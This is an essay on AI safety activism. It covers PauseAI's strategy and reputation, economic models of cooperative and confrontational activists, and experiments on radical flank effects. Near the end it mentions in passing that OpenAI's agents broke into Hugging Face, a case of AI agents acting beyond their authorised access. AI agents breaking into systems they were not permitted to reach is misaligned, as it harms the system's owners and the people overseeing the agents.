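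Another difficulty is that PauseAI Global has no chapter in China and leaves the United States to the separate PauseAI US, yet those are the countries that would have to stop. A potential donor guessed that a treaty was three times as likely if it began with American policymakers rather than Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number. An Australian volunteer replied that countries outside the rivalry could offer terms that neither power would see as surrender. Da Rui and Fournes were also seeking donations for their group, which expected to run out of money in October 2026, so they naturally presented the plan at its most hopeful.

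### The activist image

In 2024 a critic who shared PauseAI's fears urged it to change nearly everything it did. He argued that people increasingly associate activists with blocked roads, damaged paintings and lies about opponents. PauseAI had adopted the look of groups that did these things, though it did none of them itself, and he expected that look to repel more people than it attracted. When asked for evidence, he said he was going "entirely" on vibes.

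One of the protesters in the photograph he had used replied that most people thought them naive or paid by Elon Musk, but not evil. They had copied the style of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for disruptive protest, so that onlookers would understand immediately what was happening. The protester added that politicians sometimes ask lobbyists where the protests are if the issue matters so much. Another participant thought that people judge activists mainly by whether they agree with the cause. Experiments have found that extreme protests reduce support for a movement, but PauseAI's lawful marches are not extreme in that sense.

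Campaigners cannot fully control how they come across. Transformer describes how AI-generated coverage of a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic showed a pink-haired woman screaming into a megaphone in front of a banner about jobs.

Some evidence suggests that PauseAI has a reputation problem among experts. The CeSIA commenter noted that a Future of Life Institute statement against superintelligence had won much more support than PauseAI, although the demands were similar. Fournes attributed the difference to reach, since the institute spent $17 million in 2024 and PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years. He also said that people like the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle position. But this partly supports the objection, because it means that prominent allies expect to lose something by associating too closely with PauseAI.

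### Backlash and party politics

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht warned in September 2025 that safety advocates were about to make the AI policy debate worse. They had won few recent victories, and more of them now wanted to raise public alarm and organise it into pressure on politicians. He compared this to summoning spirits they could not control.

A movement that frightens an industry gives it a reason to organise against the movement. Opponents of a modest reporting bill can quote its supporters' calls for a pause and accuse them of wanting to destroy America's lead in technology. Elmore replied that companies would lobby anyway, so if safety advocates stayed quiet, the public would hear only from the industry and politicians with other aims.

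Partisanship worried her more. She imagined Donald Trump declaring that he wanted to "Pause AI" and his opponents then starting to find rapid AI development attractive. She saw no real protection except a varied coalition, and expected AI to become a party issue whether or not anyone campaigned. *The current AI strategic landscape* also describes a split between left and right as very harmful but almost inevitable, and rules out pretending to be conservative to prevent it.

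Climate change is the usual cautionary example. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* says that half the American public grew more sceptical of human-caused warming as the evidence and expert opinion converged, and concludes that forceful, detailed argument is the wrong way to persuade people.

PauseAI tries to stay non-partisan. Its Brussels conference had panellists from four political families, and its leaders look for language that people across the mainstream can accept. The CeSIA commenter defended the group by arguing that some public movement on AI is unavoidable and that one focused on catastrophe is better than the likely alternatives. This answers people who hope the public will stay out of the matter, but it is a weaker reply to those who think campaigning brings the partisan split forward by two or three years, because a cross-party law might have passed in that time.

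### Coalitions and slogans

To become large, the movement needs people whose main complaint about AI is something other than extinction. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little in common among striking Hollywood writers, residents fighting a data centre and researchers who write about the singularity. It also reports Leicht's view that AI safety is ill-suited to a broad coalition. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes concern about concentrated power as the common ground, and suggests that campaigners visit unions, churches and movements such as No Kings, which protests against Trump. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* gives nearly the opposite advice. It accepts that treaties and limits on computing power are political, but argues that every opinion on an unrelated subject reduces credibility with people who do not already agree. An alliance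 with No Kings would attract many people but probably lose many Republicans.

Partners may also want different laws. An illustrator might be content to be paid for her work, and a town might be content if the data centre moved elsewhere. A company can settle with each of them and keep training larger models.

People within PauseAI disagree about how prominent extinction should be in its campaigning. One of them hoped that supporters who joined for other reasons would later come to care about extinction, but gave up on the idea after about a year. Organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI had shared PauseAI's material, and nobody responded. This person now wants extinction "front-and-centre" in everything. Yet in 2026 PauseAI ran a campaign that used fear for jobs to introduce people to the subject. A director of its Australian chapter estimated that about half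 of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances, although the chapter keeps extinction at the centre of its message to politicians. Someone who attended the February march in London complained that PauseAI's speaker there never mentioned extinction.

The same marcher disputed the claim in da Rui and Fournes's appeal that people who came to the closing assembly because of present-day harms converged on a pause "of their own accord". The marcher said that people sat at tables of about eight, listed their worries and changed nobody's mind, and that the organising groups had agreed beforehand to demand a pause.

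Critics found larger errors in PauseAI's written proposals. Its website once suggested requiring approval to train any model with more than about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. One critic said he could train a model of that size himself. The site also proposed banning models expected to score above 86% on a standard multiple-choice test unless someone could guarantee their safety, and many harmless models soon passed that mark. A defender replied that the page was probably out of date and that PauseAI did not mind pausing too early.

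Elmore's more general defence is that campaigners should say what a law must achieve and leave the drafting to others. Da Rui and Fournes likewise call the pause an instrument they would give up for a better one, and say that a movement cannot rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies. This division of labour is fair, but it does not excuse factual mistakes, and a volunteer has fewer listeners who would catch them than Shlegeris does.

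### Credible to whom

An audience's ability to check technical claims is only one factor in credibility. Engineers at AI companies know the people campaigners criticise, and legislators must be able to defend a meeting to colleagues and voters. The public can rarely check claims or credentials, and may instead ask whether people who warn of extinction act as though they believe it.

In the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one commenter urged campaigners to say "The people building superintelligence are evil." He had already argued, in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), that moral stigma against researchers, companies and their funders could delay AGI. He reasoned that parents denounce anyone who threatens their children, so if campaigners say that AI could kill everyone's children but stay on friendly terms with its builders, ordinary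 people will conclude that the threat is not real. On this view, the harsh statement makes the warning more believable. Elmore made a similar point about safety staff at AI companies, whose jobs puzzle people who wonder why anyone would help to build something so dangerous.

An engineer at one of those companies, however, will probably think the statement is false, because she knows colleagues who took the job to reduce the danger. She may then trust the speaker less about things she has not checked, and she has less reason to pass on a worrying test result to someone who calls her evil. Another commenter warned that the label leaves no room for people to change their minds gradually, and a third warned that people who apply it wrongly cannot simply take it back.

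A legislator whose government is seeking AI investment would find it awkward to appear beside the speaker, while one with angry constituents might welcome the support.

A milder version, "What they are doing is wrong", might keep much of the public's trust while alienating fewer engineers. The commenter who worried about taking the label back believes most people at the big AI companies are contributing to the worst atrocity in human history, but would not call all of them evil.

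Harsh campaigning aimed at the public also reaches the engineers whom moderates address more gently, because everyone can read the same posts. In the discussion of PauseAI's 2026 appeal, a policy advocate accused Elmore of vicious personal attacks on him and others on social media. He said he would never give money to PauseAI US while she was associated with it, nor to PauseAI Global while it kept the same name and failed to describe accurately how closely the two had been linked at the start. A prospective donor who had also read her posts found much of what she wrote appealing. PauseAI's leaders had stated at the top of the appeal that PauseAI US was a distinct organisation, but another commenter told them that only a new name would stop each group's conduct from affecting the other's reputation.

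## Models of a company facing a cooperative and a confrontational group

Elmore's prediction that frightened companies would beg outsiders to test their models closely resembles a result in economics. The economist David Baron introduced the idea of private politics, or trying to change a company's conduct through pressure or cooperation instead of law. Baron's *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (2012) models firms that face two kinds of activist. A confrontational activist demands a change and threatens a damaging campaign if the firm refuses. A cooperative activist offers expertise or lends the firm legitimacy. Firms compete harder to work with the cooperative activist when the threatened campaign is worse.

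In the bargaining form of the radical flank effect, moderates gain leverage because a company fears a more confrontational group. The assumptions in a model of this effect matter more than the algebra, because the model can show when the effect would occur but not whether AI companies and their critics meet those conditions.

### When a firm gives in

The simplest version has one activist and one firm. In Baron and Diermeier (2005), *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, the activist moves first and announces a demand, a reward for meeting it and a harm for refusing. The reward might be public praise or a seal of approval. The harm might be a boycott, bad publicity or students who obstruct the firm's recruiting. The firm then accepts or refuses, and it accepts if

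profit after conceding + reward ≥ profit from carrying on − harm.

A firm will give up at most the value of the activist's reward plus the harm it avoids. Baron and Diermeier compare this to extortion, since the firm ends up worse off than if the activist had never appeared. The threat works only if the activist can promise to call off the campaign once the firm gives in, because a firm that expects protests either way avoids no harm by conceding.

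### Two firms bidding for one partner

Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, built on the 2012 model. They have two firms, one that only maximises profit and one that already regulates itself a little. The second firm has already paid for its existing policy, so from here on both have the same incentives. The game runs as follows:

1. The cooperative group decides how much money to give to the confrontational group's campaign. In another version, the confrontational group asks for the money.
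2. Both firms learn how much harm, h, the campaign would do. Each then offers to change its practices at a cost to itself of x.
3. The cooperative group picks one firm. That firm carries out its offer and receives an endorsement worth r.
4. The confrontational group campaigns against the other firm, which gives in and loses h.

The chosen firm ends up with r − x and the other with −h, so a firm is better off being chosen as long as x is less than r + h. If one firm offers less than that, its rival can win by offering slightly more, so both offers rise to r + h. With an endorsement worth $20 and a campaign that would cost $30, each firm offers $50. The winner is then $30 worse off, the same as the loser. The cooperative group gets the full benefit of the other group's threat without threatening anyone itself.

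Firms bid less if they suspect that the cooperative group has a favourite. If its bias could be worth up to $5 in either firm's favour, a slightly lower bid still has a chance of winning, so each firm offers $45 instead of $50. If the firms expect the group to favour a particular one of them, that firm can offer less than its rival and still usually win, provided both face the same threat.

### Why a moderate might pay for a radical campaign

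The confrontational group's campaign benefits the cooperative group. Economists call this uncompensated benefit a positive externality, and it gives the cooperative group a reason to help fund the campaign. In the model of Baron, Neale and Rao, the cooperative group pays half of the campaign's cost if it cares about what both groups achieve, and a smaller share if it cares only about its own achievements.

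Donors can do the same thing by funding both kinds of group. In 2013 the Tides Foundation gave $97,000 to the Rainforest Action Network, which runs aggressive campaigns against companies, and more than $100,000 to the Environmental Defense Fund, which works with Walmart and McDonald's.

The model assumes that firms never observe payments between the two groups. An AI company that discovered its safety adviser was funding a blockade of its offices would presumably look for another adviser. Even suspected support can be awkward for a group. Critics of the animal rights group PETA, for example, suggested in congressional hearings that it supported a periodical affiliated with the more extreme Animal Liberation Front.

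### The privacy experiment

Baron, Neale and Rao then had people play the game online. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each person one role. About 72% passed the checks, which left 837 usable responses. Most of the pay depended on how well people did in their roles, though it came to only $1.00 to $1.50 for 6 to 12 minutes.

The two imaginary firms, Adcom and Tracker, had developed ways of identifying internet users for advertisers, and each stood to earn $100. Adcom had already spent $10 on a basic privacy policy. A cooperative group called PrivacyPlus could give one firm an endorsement worth $20. A confrontational group called Stryker threatened the other with a hacking campaign. Stryker had $10 of its own to spend, and PrivacyPlus could add to that.

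| PrivacyPlus gives | Harm to the target | Offer predicted without favouritism | PrivacyPlus players who chose this |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30 | $50 | 32% |
| $10 | $45 | $65 | About half |
| $20 | $52 | $72 | 17% |

Average offers rose with the threat, as the theory predicts, but fell short of the predicted amounts by $8 to $14. The rise is weaker evidence than it looks because players saw the three threats in ascending order, and the researchers excluded anyone who lowered an offer as the threat increased. They thought these players had probably misunderstood the game. That may be true, but these were also the players most likely to contradict the result.

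The contributions are more informative, because the instructions never mentioned that a stronger campaign would help PrivacyPlus. About two thirds of PrivacyPlus players paid for one anyway. Those who said they cared about both groups' achievements gave $11.20 on average, compared with $4.70 among those who said they cared only about their own group's.

Players also favoured Adcom. The researchers drew both firms' offers at random from the same range, yet 69% of PrivacyPlus players chose Adcom. A separate set of Stryker players, who could spend different amounts against the two firms, spent an average of about $12 against Adcom and about $21 against Tracker. The theory allows for favouritism but does not predict which firm will benefit, so the preference for Adcom is a finding about the participants, who knew little about the firm except that it had a privacy policy and a mission beyond profit.

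Because the players never met online, the researchers combined their choices at random, 120,000 times for each version of the game. When both firms faced the same threat, Adcom won the partnership in 67% to 70% of plays despite offering about $2 less than Tracker. When Stryker could be more lenient toward Adcom, that share fell to between 51% and 63%, because Adcom offered less when it had less to fear.

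Baron, Neale and Rao ran the experiment to measure favouritism and see whether people notice that one group's campaign helps the other, not to test the theory. They also found that players' opinions of how extreme the groups were had little effect on the choice of partner or on contributions. But people paid according to a table of payoffs have little reason to act on such opinions, so the experiment can't rule out that radicals make moderates look more reasonable in real life.

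### A worked example

In the 2016 game, a deal with the cooperative group gives complete protection from a campaign that would otherwise be certain. AI companies can't count on either. The following simpler example, which is the author's own and comes from none of these papers, relaxes both assumptions. Let

- b be the value to the company of the moderate's help,
- p the chance of a campaign if there is no deal,
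- s the share by which a deal cuts that chance, and
- H the harm that a campaign would do.

Without a deal, the company expects to lose p × H. With one, it gains b, pays for the concession and still expects to lose (1 − s) × p × H. The largest concession it will accept is therefore

C = b + s × p × H.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the moderate's help is worth $2 million, the chance of a campaign is 20%, and a deal would halve that chance.

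| Situation | b | s | H | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2m | 0.5 | $50m | $7m |
| A more damaging campaign | $2m | 0.5 | $100m | $12m |
| A deal gives no protection | $2m | 0 | $50m | $2m |
| A more damaging campaign makes the moderate's help worthless | $0 | 0.5 | $100m | $10m |
| A more damaging campaign makes the moderate a liability | −$4m | 0.5 | $100m | $6m |

The last two rows show how a campaign can discredit the moderate. If legislators start to distrust everyone who talks about extinction, the moderate's endorsement loses value and b falls. At first the moderate still gains, because the company's greater fear outweighs the loss. But if being seen with the moderate costs the company $4 million, it will concede less than it would have before the campaign escalated. If a deal gives no protection, nothing offsets the fall in b, and the moderate loses.

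C is the most the company would accept, and the moderate may get much less. In the 2016 game, the firms outbid each other because the cooperative group can work with only one of them. But an outside group that tests AI models has no reason to stop at one company, and if every company can have the testers, none has to outbid the rest. A co-opted moderate may also ask for little. In the starting case, a moderate who settles for $1 million has given the company $7 million worth of help and protection. Stop AI's members might see this as an example of what they complain about in insiders.

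The formula also implies that concessions are easier to win when they cost the company less. A company that would concede $7 million may well agree to better monitoring, but stopping the training of new models could cost it billions. With the same p and s, it would accept a $10 billion concession only if a campaign threatened it with roughly $100 billion in harm. So protests can plausibly win the kind of measure Shlegeris wants without bringing PauseAI close to the voluntary pause it wants. PauseAI's leaders can reasonably answer that this is why they want a law.

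### Whether protesters stop when a moderate gets a deal

Much depends on s, the protection that a deal provides, which Baron, Neale and Rao accept is often partial. Environmental groups may have criticized Walmart less after it began working with the Environmental Defense Fund, but groups backed by trade unions kept campaigning over its treatment of unions. During the nine years that PETA worked with McDonald's, the Animal Rights Militia, an extremist group, attacked two of the company's restaurants in California.

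In *Ripple effects*, Odziemkowska and McDonnell (2024) studied how firms dealt with 136 environmental organisations and concluded that a firm's collaboration with one group reduces protests, lawsuits and similar actions by other groups too. They argue that this effect works through the networks and identities that activists share.

AI campaigners share networks as well, but not all of them want something a company can give. PauseAI campaigned over Google DeepMind's broken testing commitments and would have had nothing to protest if the company had kept them, so a deal on testing could have protected the company. Stop AI wants the companies closed. A testing agreement gives its members no reason to stop protesting at the entrance, and they may even see it as cover for the company to carry on. If a deal raised the chance of a campaign from 20% to 24%, s would be negative, and in the starting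 case that would be enough to reduce C to zero.

Baron (2016), *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism*, reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model. Citizens fund activists, who may be moderate or radical, and there are more firms than the activists can target. Each firm must decide how far to regulate itself before it knows whether activists will target it. Activists cannot promise to leave a firm alone, so a firm that wants to be safe must regulate itself enough that an activist who did target it would no longer find a campaign worthwhile.

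This gives activists leverage over many firms that they will never target, though each firm is less likely to be targeted when there are many others. The more radical the activists, the more a firm must do to forestall them, and some firms prefer to risk being targeted. An AI company could hardly do enough to satisfy protesters who want it to shut down, so they may frighten it a good deal without giving it any reason to concede more to moderates.

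### How much a campaign can hurt

H is hard to estimate for an AI company, and it may be small. Baron's 2016 model distinguishes soft firms, which are vulnerable to campaigns, from hard ones. Radicals target harder firms than moderates do, but some firms are so hard that they ignore activists and maximise profit. Activists may still reach these firms through their suppliers and customers.

The Rainforest Action Network campaigned against Boise Cascade, a timber company that the public hardly knew. According to Baron and Diermeier, it first targeted businesses that bought the company's products, including Kinko's and Home Depot. Lowe's, another chain of home improvement stores, gave in before the network had run any advertisements against it. Boise Cascade then agreed to stop logging old-growth forests.

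Pull the Plug's protest against Nvidia and local fights over data centres similarly put pressure on AI companies' suppliers. AI companies may be more vulnerable through their staff, because if a company's reputation made it hard to recruit engineers, it could not easily solve the problem with money.

Most campaigns also need the public to care, and a more radical message may not help with that. In *Moderate Versus Radical NGOs*, Espinosa and Treich (2021) studied the public rather than firms, using a 2019 laboratory experiment in Rennes with 307 participants, whose average age was 22. One group read a text urging people to eat less meat and avoid intensive farming. A second group read a text urging people to give up animal products altogether. The two texts differed only in the title and last paragraph. A third group read nothing.

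Both texts weakened people's justifications for eating meat, by 5.2 points out of 100 for the moderate text and 3.4 for the radical one, though the difference between the two could be chance. But when the researchers invited people to donate to an animal charity, sign petitions or subscribe to a newsletter on plant-based food, the moderate text did not noticeably change what they did, and the radical text may have made them less willing. Espinosa and Treich think people resented the message enough to cancel out its persuasive effect.

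If AI campaigns work the same way, a demand to shut the companies down would not necessarily expose them to more public anger than a demand for better testing. But the participants in Rennes read a short text about meat, which is very different from a march, a blockade or a campaign that drives away a company's customers.

### Why protesters go to Anthropic

Anthropic does not seem to enjoy the favouritism that Adcom did. Many people who worry about AI consider it the most careful of the frontier AI companies, but protesters gathered at its offices repeatedly in 2026. Baron's 2012 paper suggests that protesters would target a less careful company. In its model, when the threatened campaign is too weak to make firms give in, the cooperative activist picks a socially responsible firm and the confrontational one campaigns against a firm that cares only about profit.

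Other models make the protests less surprising. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a firm that is more likely to give in faces a more aggressive campaign, because the activist probably won't have to go to the expense of carrying out the threat. *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* likewise implies that activists expect to gain more from soft firms. *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* implies that if rivals sell distinct products, an activist tends to target the firm that is already more inclined to regulate itself. By that reasoning, Anthropic's concern about safety is one reason to picket it.

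Alternatively, the protesters may not regard Anthropic as a self-regulating firm. Someone who wants all frontier training to stop may consider the differences between its safeguards and OpenAI's trivial. Protesters have also targeted OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic has an office in San Francisco, where many activists live. A fair test would compare the pressure on each company after allowing for its size and location.

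In the 2016 game, firms gain from having activists on their side, which gives them a reason to regulate themselves early. If caution attracts protesters instead, an AI company has one less reason to be cautious.

### When a rival gains from restraint

In the privacy game, a firm that protects its users does some good whatever its competitor does. AI development is different because the danger from one company depends partly on what the others build. If Anthropic stopped training new models, its customers, investors and some of its staff could move to a rival that kept going. Anthropic would lose a great deal and might reduce the danger only slightly. This problem applies much less to better monitoring of its own models, which is also a reason to favour the measures that moderates ask for.

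Baron and Diermeier pointed out that a firm that concedes falls behind its competitors, and so has a reason to persuade them to make the same concessions. After Citigroup gave in to the Rainforest Action Network over its financing of environmentally harmful projects, its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to telephone the network's next two targets, Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, and urge them to make similar changes. The network accepted his offer. Citigroup and three other banks also set up the Equator Principles, a set of standards for projects they finance, and a decade later Baron, Neale and Rao counted 80 participating banks in 34 countries.

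Stop the AI Race first asked companies for a conditional promise to pause, which was meant to remove the disadvantage of pausing alone. But a single well-funded company that refused to pause could undermine the arrangement, unlike a lending standard, which a bank can adopt even if a few competitors hold out.

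## Experiments on how radical groups change support for moderate ones

A radical group might help moderate groups by making the public like them better, even if it frightens no company. Psychologists test this by giving people short descriptions of two protest groups. They vary one group's actions, keep the other's description the same, and ask people how much they support each group. They assign the versions at random, so a reliable difference in the answers must come from the text. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment about AI, so the evidence comes mostly from animal rights and climate protests.

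Most of these studies report effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If d is 0.14, a person who read one version will express more support than a person who read the other about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean the text made no difference. If d is 0.50, the figure is about 64%.

### What extreme tactics cost the group that uses them

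Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six experiments in 2020 on extreme protest, which they defined as protest that seems very disruptive, harmful to others, or both. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Nittle, 2021) reports that extreme tactics made people identify less with the movement, even when they shared its politics. Conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic. Liberals turned against protesters who caused a traffic jam to keep Donald Trump's supporters from reaching one of his campaign events. People tended to see such tactics as immoral, and then found it hard to sympathise with the protesters.

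Activists don't seem to expect this. The researchers surveyed 121 of them, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, which they believed would win the public over.

The researchers called their finding a dilemma because extreme protest is also effective at attracting attention and pressuring institutions. Experiments like theirs don't measure how much attention a protest gets, since every participant has to read about it. Outside the laboratory, a polite march may make a good impression but reach few people.

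### Tactics and demands have different effects

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments on how one group's extreme tactics affect support for a moderate group in the same movement. The experiments had 2,772 participants in total, recruited through Mechanical Turk.

In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group whose goals and tactics varied between versions of the description. The group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to the use of animals for food. It either held marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic and office entrances, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group that held peaceful demonstrations against cruelty.

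The second experiment, which was preregistered and had 1,656 participants, was about climate activism. Depending on the version, one group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The other, moderate group lobbied, petitioned and demonstrated peacefully.

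| What the other group was like | Support for the moderate animal group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate demand | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical tactics, moderate demand | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Moderate tactics, radical demand | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, radical demand | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics increased average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment. Both differences are small, with a d of about 0.14. In the climate experiment, people also became slightly more willing to sign the moderate group's petitions or attend its events. Radical demands had no clear effect on support for the moderates in either experiment.

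Radical demands did reduce support for the group that made them. In the animal experiment, support for a group fell by 1.9 points when it called for an end to all animal farming, twice as much as when it used radical tactics. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders pay more attention to what activists do than to how they word their aims.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that PauseAI's marches will increase public support for Redwood or METR, because PauseAI combines a very large demand with lawful tactics. Stop AI, which blocks doors, looks more promising as a radical flank, but it also wants a permanent ban on AGI. The table suggests that radical tactics help moderates less when the demand is also radical. With a radical demand, they added only 0.05 points in the animal experiment and 2.6 in the climate experiment, compared with 0.42 and 5.1 with a moderate demand, though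 those gaps could be due to chance. Stop AI's sit-ins are also much milder than throwing stones at employees' cars.

### Why people warm to the moderates

Simpson and colleagues favour contrast as the explanation. Next to people who throw stones, a group that lobbies and marches looks less radical than it otherwise would. Readers then identify with it more, feeling that its members are like them, and so support it more. The answers in both experiments fit this sequence. But the researchers measured the intermediate steps without varying them, so some readers may have identified with the moderates because they already supported them.

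There was also slight evidence of guilt by association. Readers of the violent version expected other people to support the moderate climate group more. When the researchers adjusted for that belief, the effect of the violent tactics on support for the moderates became negative. So the article may have lowered support for the moderates through association but raised it more through contrast.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design probably helped produce the contrast effect, because people read about the two groups within minutes of each other. Someone who hears about a blockade in March and a testing organisation in June may remember only that both had something to do with AI.

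### Other researchers' results

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) ran two similar experiments, reported in *The Radical Flank*, before Simpson's results came out. In the first, 485 people in Britain read a fake newspaper article about a university that was cutting back on sustainable food. A group called PlanetVeg demonstrated peacefully and emailed staff and students. In one version, a smaller group called SuperGreens was also peaceful. In another, SuperGreens harassed people who ignored its petition, and its demonstration injured a security guard. Support for PlanetVeg was 3.36 out of 7 when SuperGreens was peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent (effect size d = 0.50).

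Dasch and her colleagues also wrote a third version, in which both groups were violent, to test whether a violent group looks worse beside a peaceful one. The British readers supported the violent SuperGreens about equally whether the other group was peaceful or violent.

The American experiment, with 455 people and an article about fracking, had nearly the opposite result. The peaceful group gained only 0.16, which could be chance, while the violent group lost a lot of support relative to it (d = 0.54). Dasch and colleagues suggest this might be because the American article, unlike the other, said the two groups had split from a single group over tactics. If so, the result matters for AI, because Stop AI's founders left PauseAI in a dispute over tactics.

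The British results also cast some doubt on the first step of Simpson's explanation, that moderates come to look less radical. When SuperGreens was violent, readers rated PlanetVeg as slightly *more* extreme, yet they identified with it more and supported it more. The evidence is therefore stronger for increased identification with the moderates than for the first step.

The one direct attempt to repeat the British experiment, *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025), gave the peaceful and mixed versions to 127 Americans and found practically no difference in support for PlanetVeg (d = 0.03). The study was small and not peer-reviewed, and its participants lived in a different country from the original ones. With so few people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to nearly 0.4. That range makes the original 0.50 look too high, but an effect of the size that Simpson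 found is well within it. In an earlier plan, Kane had calculated that reliably detecting an effect of 0.16 would take 615 people in each group.

Two larger experiments, both preregistered and available as preprints, had conflicting results. *They're going too far* surveyed 1,407 Austrian adults and found that a radical climate group increased support for a moderate one, but only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. Moderates who endorsed those actions gained no support. Participants also saw the moderates who kept their distance as less radical and identified with them more, which fits Simpson's explanation.

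The French experiment is the strongest evidence against the idea that radical groups help moderate ones. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* compared responses to four protests among a representative sample of 8,001 people in France: a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests did not detectably increase support for a more moderate climate group. They reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger reductions for more extreme protests.

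An experiment that large should have detected an effect the size of Simpson's. Perhaps radicals make moderates look better only when they do something as extreme as throwing stones at employees, and occupying an office is not extreme enough. If so, AI moderates have little to gain from Stop AI's sit-ins and would benefit only from violent protests, which they would not want.

The studies also differ on whether radical protest damages the wider cause. Simpson and colleagues found no drop in support for climate policy or in people's willingness to eat less meat. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two further experiments, with 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults, in which activists either held placards at a rally or blockaded property and spray-painted it. The researchers concluded that disruption can alienate people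 from the activists, but found no evidence that it hurts the climate movement as a whole. The French sample was more than ten times as large as these two combined, so its less favorable finding deserves considerable weight.

### When both effects can happen together

Feinberg's and Simpson's results are compatible because they concern different groups. A tactic can make people dislike the group that uses it and, for the same reason, prefer one that doesn't. Both effects appeared in Simpson's animal-rights experiment, where support for the group using radical tactics fell by 0.95 points, about four times as much as support for the moderate group rose. Whether such tactics help overall depends on which group is more likely to get something done.

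The most important condition is that the audience can tell the groups apart. The experiments made this easy by giving each group its own name and paragraph, and Simpson's included questions to check that participants had understood. Some real audiences can do this too. In *Reasonable or radical?*, a representative sample of 1,002 Germans viewed climate activists who glue themselves to streets much more negatively than those who march. But Germans had seen plenty of both kinds of protest, whereas few people could say how PauseAI differs from Stop AI.

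The groups are not always easy to tell apart, as the rally and sit-in outside Anthropic on 19 November showed. According to Transformer, the suspect in the attack on Altman's home had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's forum, and newspaper readers may remember those better than the group's condemnation of the attack. Opponents of regulation also have a reason to treat everyone who mentions extinction as one movement. If these opponents succeed, Simpson and colleagues expect that the benefit to moderates will shrink and might become a loss.

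News reports can also make it harder to tell radical and moderate groups apart. *Do Words Matter* (2026) notes that earlier research used neutral descriptions of radical protest, while real coverage often judges the activists or is plainly biased.

Moderates can improve their chances of gaining support by publicly rejecting the radicals' tactics, as PauseAI US already does. The Austrian experiment supports this, but it compared moderates who distanced themselves from the radicals with moderates who endorsed them, so it provides little evidence about moderates who keep quiet. The moderates in Simpson's experiment kept quiet and still gained a little support. Public criticism could also anger the radicals, and none of these experiments measured that.

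The effect also depends on the groups using different tactics. Redwood and PauseAI differ mainly in how much they ask for, and Simpson's results suggest that this alone will not help Redwood much. PauseAI and Stop AI differ mainly in tactics, so PauseAI may be the AI group with the most to gain from Stop AI, even though it rejects any association with them.

It is less clear whether the audience also has to sympathise with the cause. In the American experiment by Dasch and colleagues, people with strong environmental concerns supported the peaceful group more when the other group was violent, but other people did not. That difference could be due to chance, and Simpson found no difference between Republicans and Democrats.

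### Experiments on messages about AI

Researchers have done more work on how people respond to warnings about AI. Hoes and Gilardi tested the long-standing complaint that campaigners' talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI is already doing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people in their experiment who read stories about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. So Soares's blunt warnings need not draw public attention away from campaigns on jobs or privacy. Those campaigns could still lose the attention of regulators or funders, which the experiment did not cover.

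The risk of extinction seems to motivate people to act much less than other harms from AI do. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various AI harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. According to Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group raises money from foundations, charities and individual donors for work on AI safety, climate and animal rights. It is therefore sympathetic to campaigners, but has no obvious reason to want this result.

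*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a similar ranking from a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about threats to jobs and children were the most effective at mobilising people, and messages about existential risk were the least effective. The paper attributes this to psychological barriers and argues that campaigning directly on extinction may not be viable.

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggested a way to combine the two kinds of message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, describes sessions with conservative and liberal men and women shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The story that worked with all of them began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face break-in and ended with catastrophe. Because this was not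 a randomised trial, the findings cannot show that the same material would have failed in a different order.

These results are reasonably consistent. Stories about extinction worry people without making them want to do much. But a message can also get people to act without increasing their support for a pause. For example, someone who reads about jobs may be eager to sign a petition for retraining. A trial that scored messages by support for a treaty might rank them differently and would be more useful to PauseAI and MIRI.

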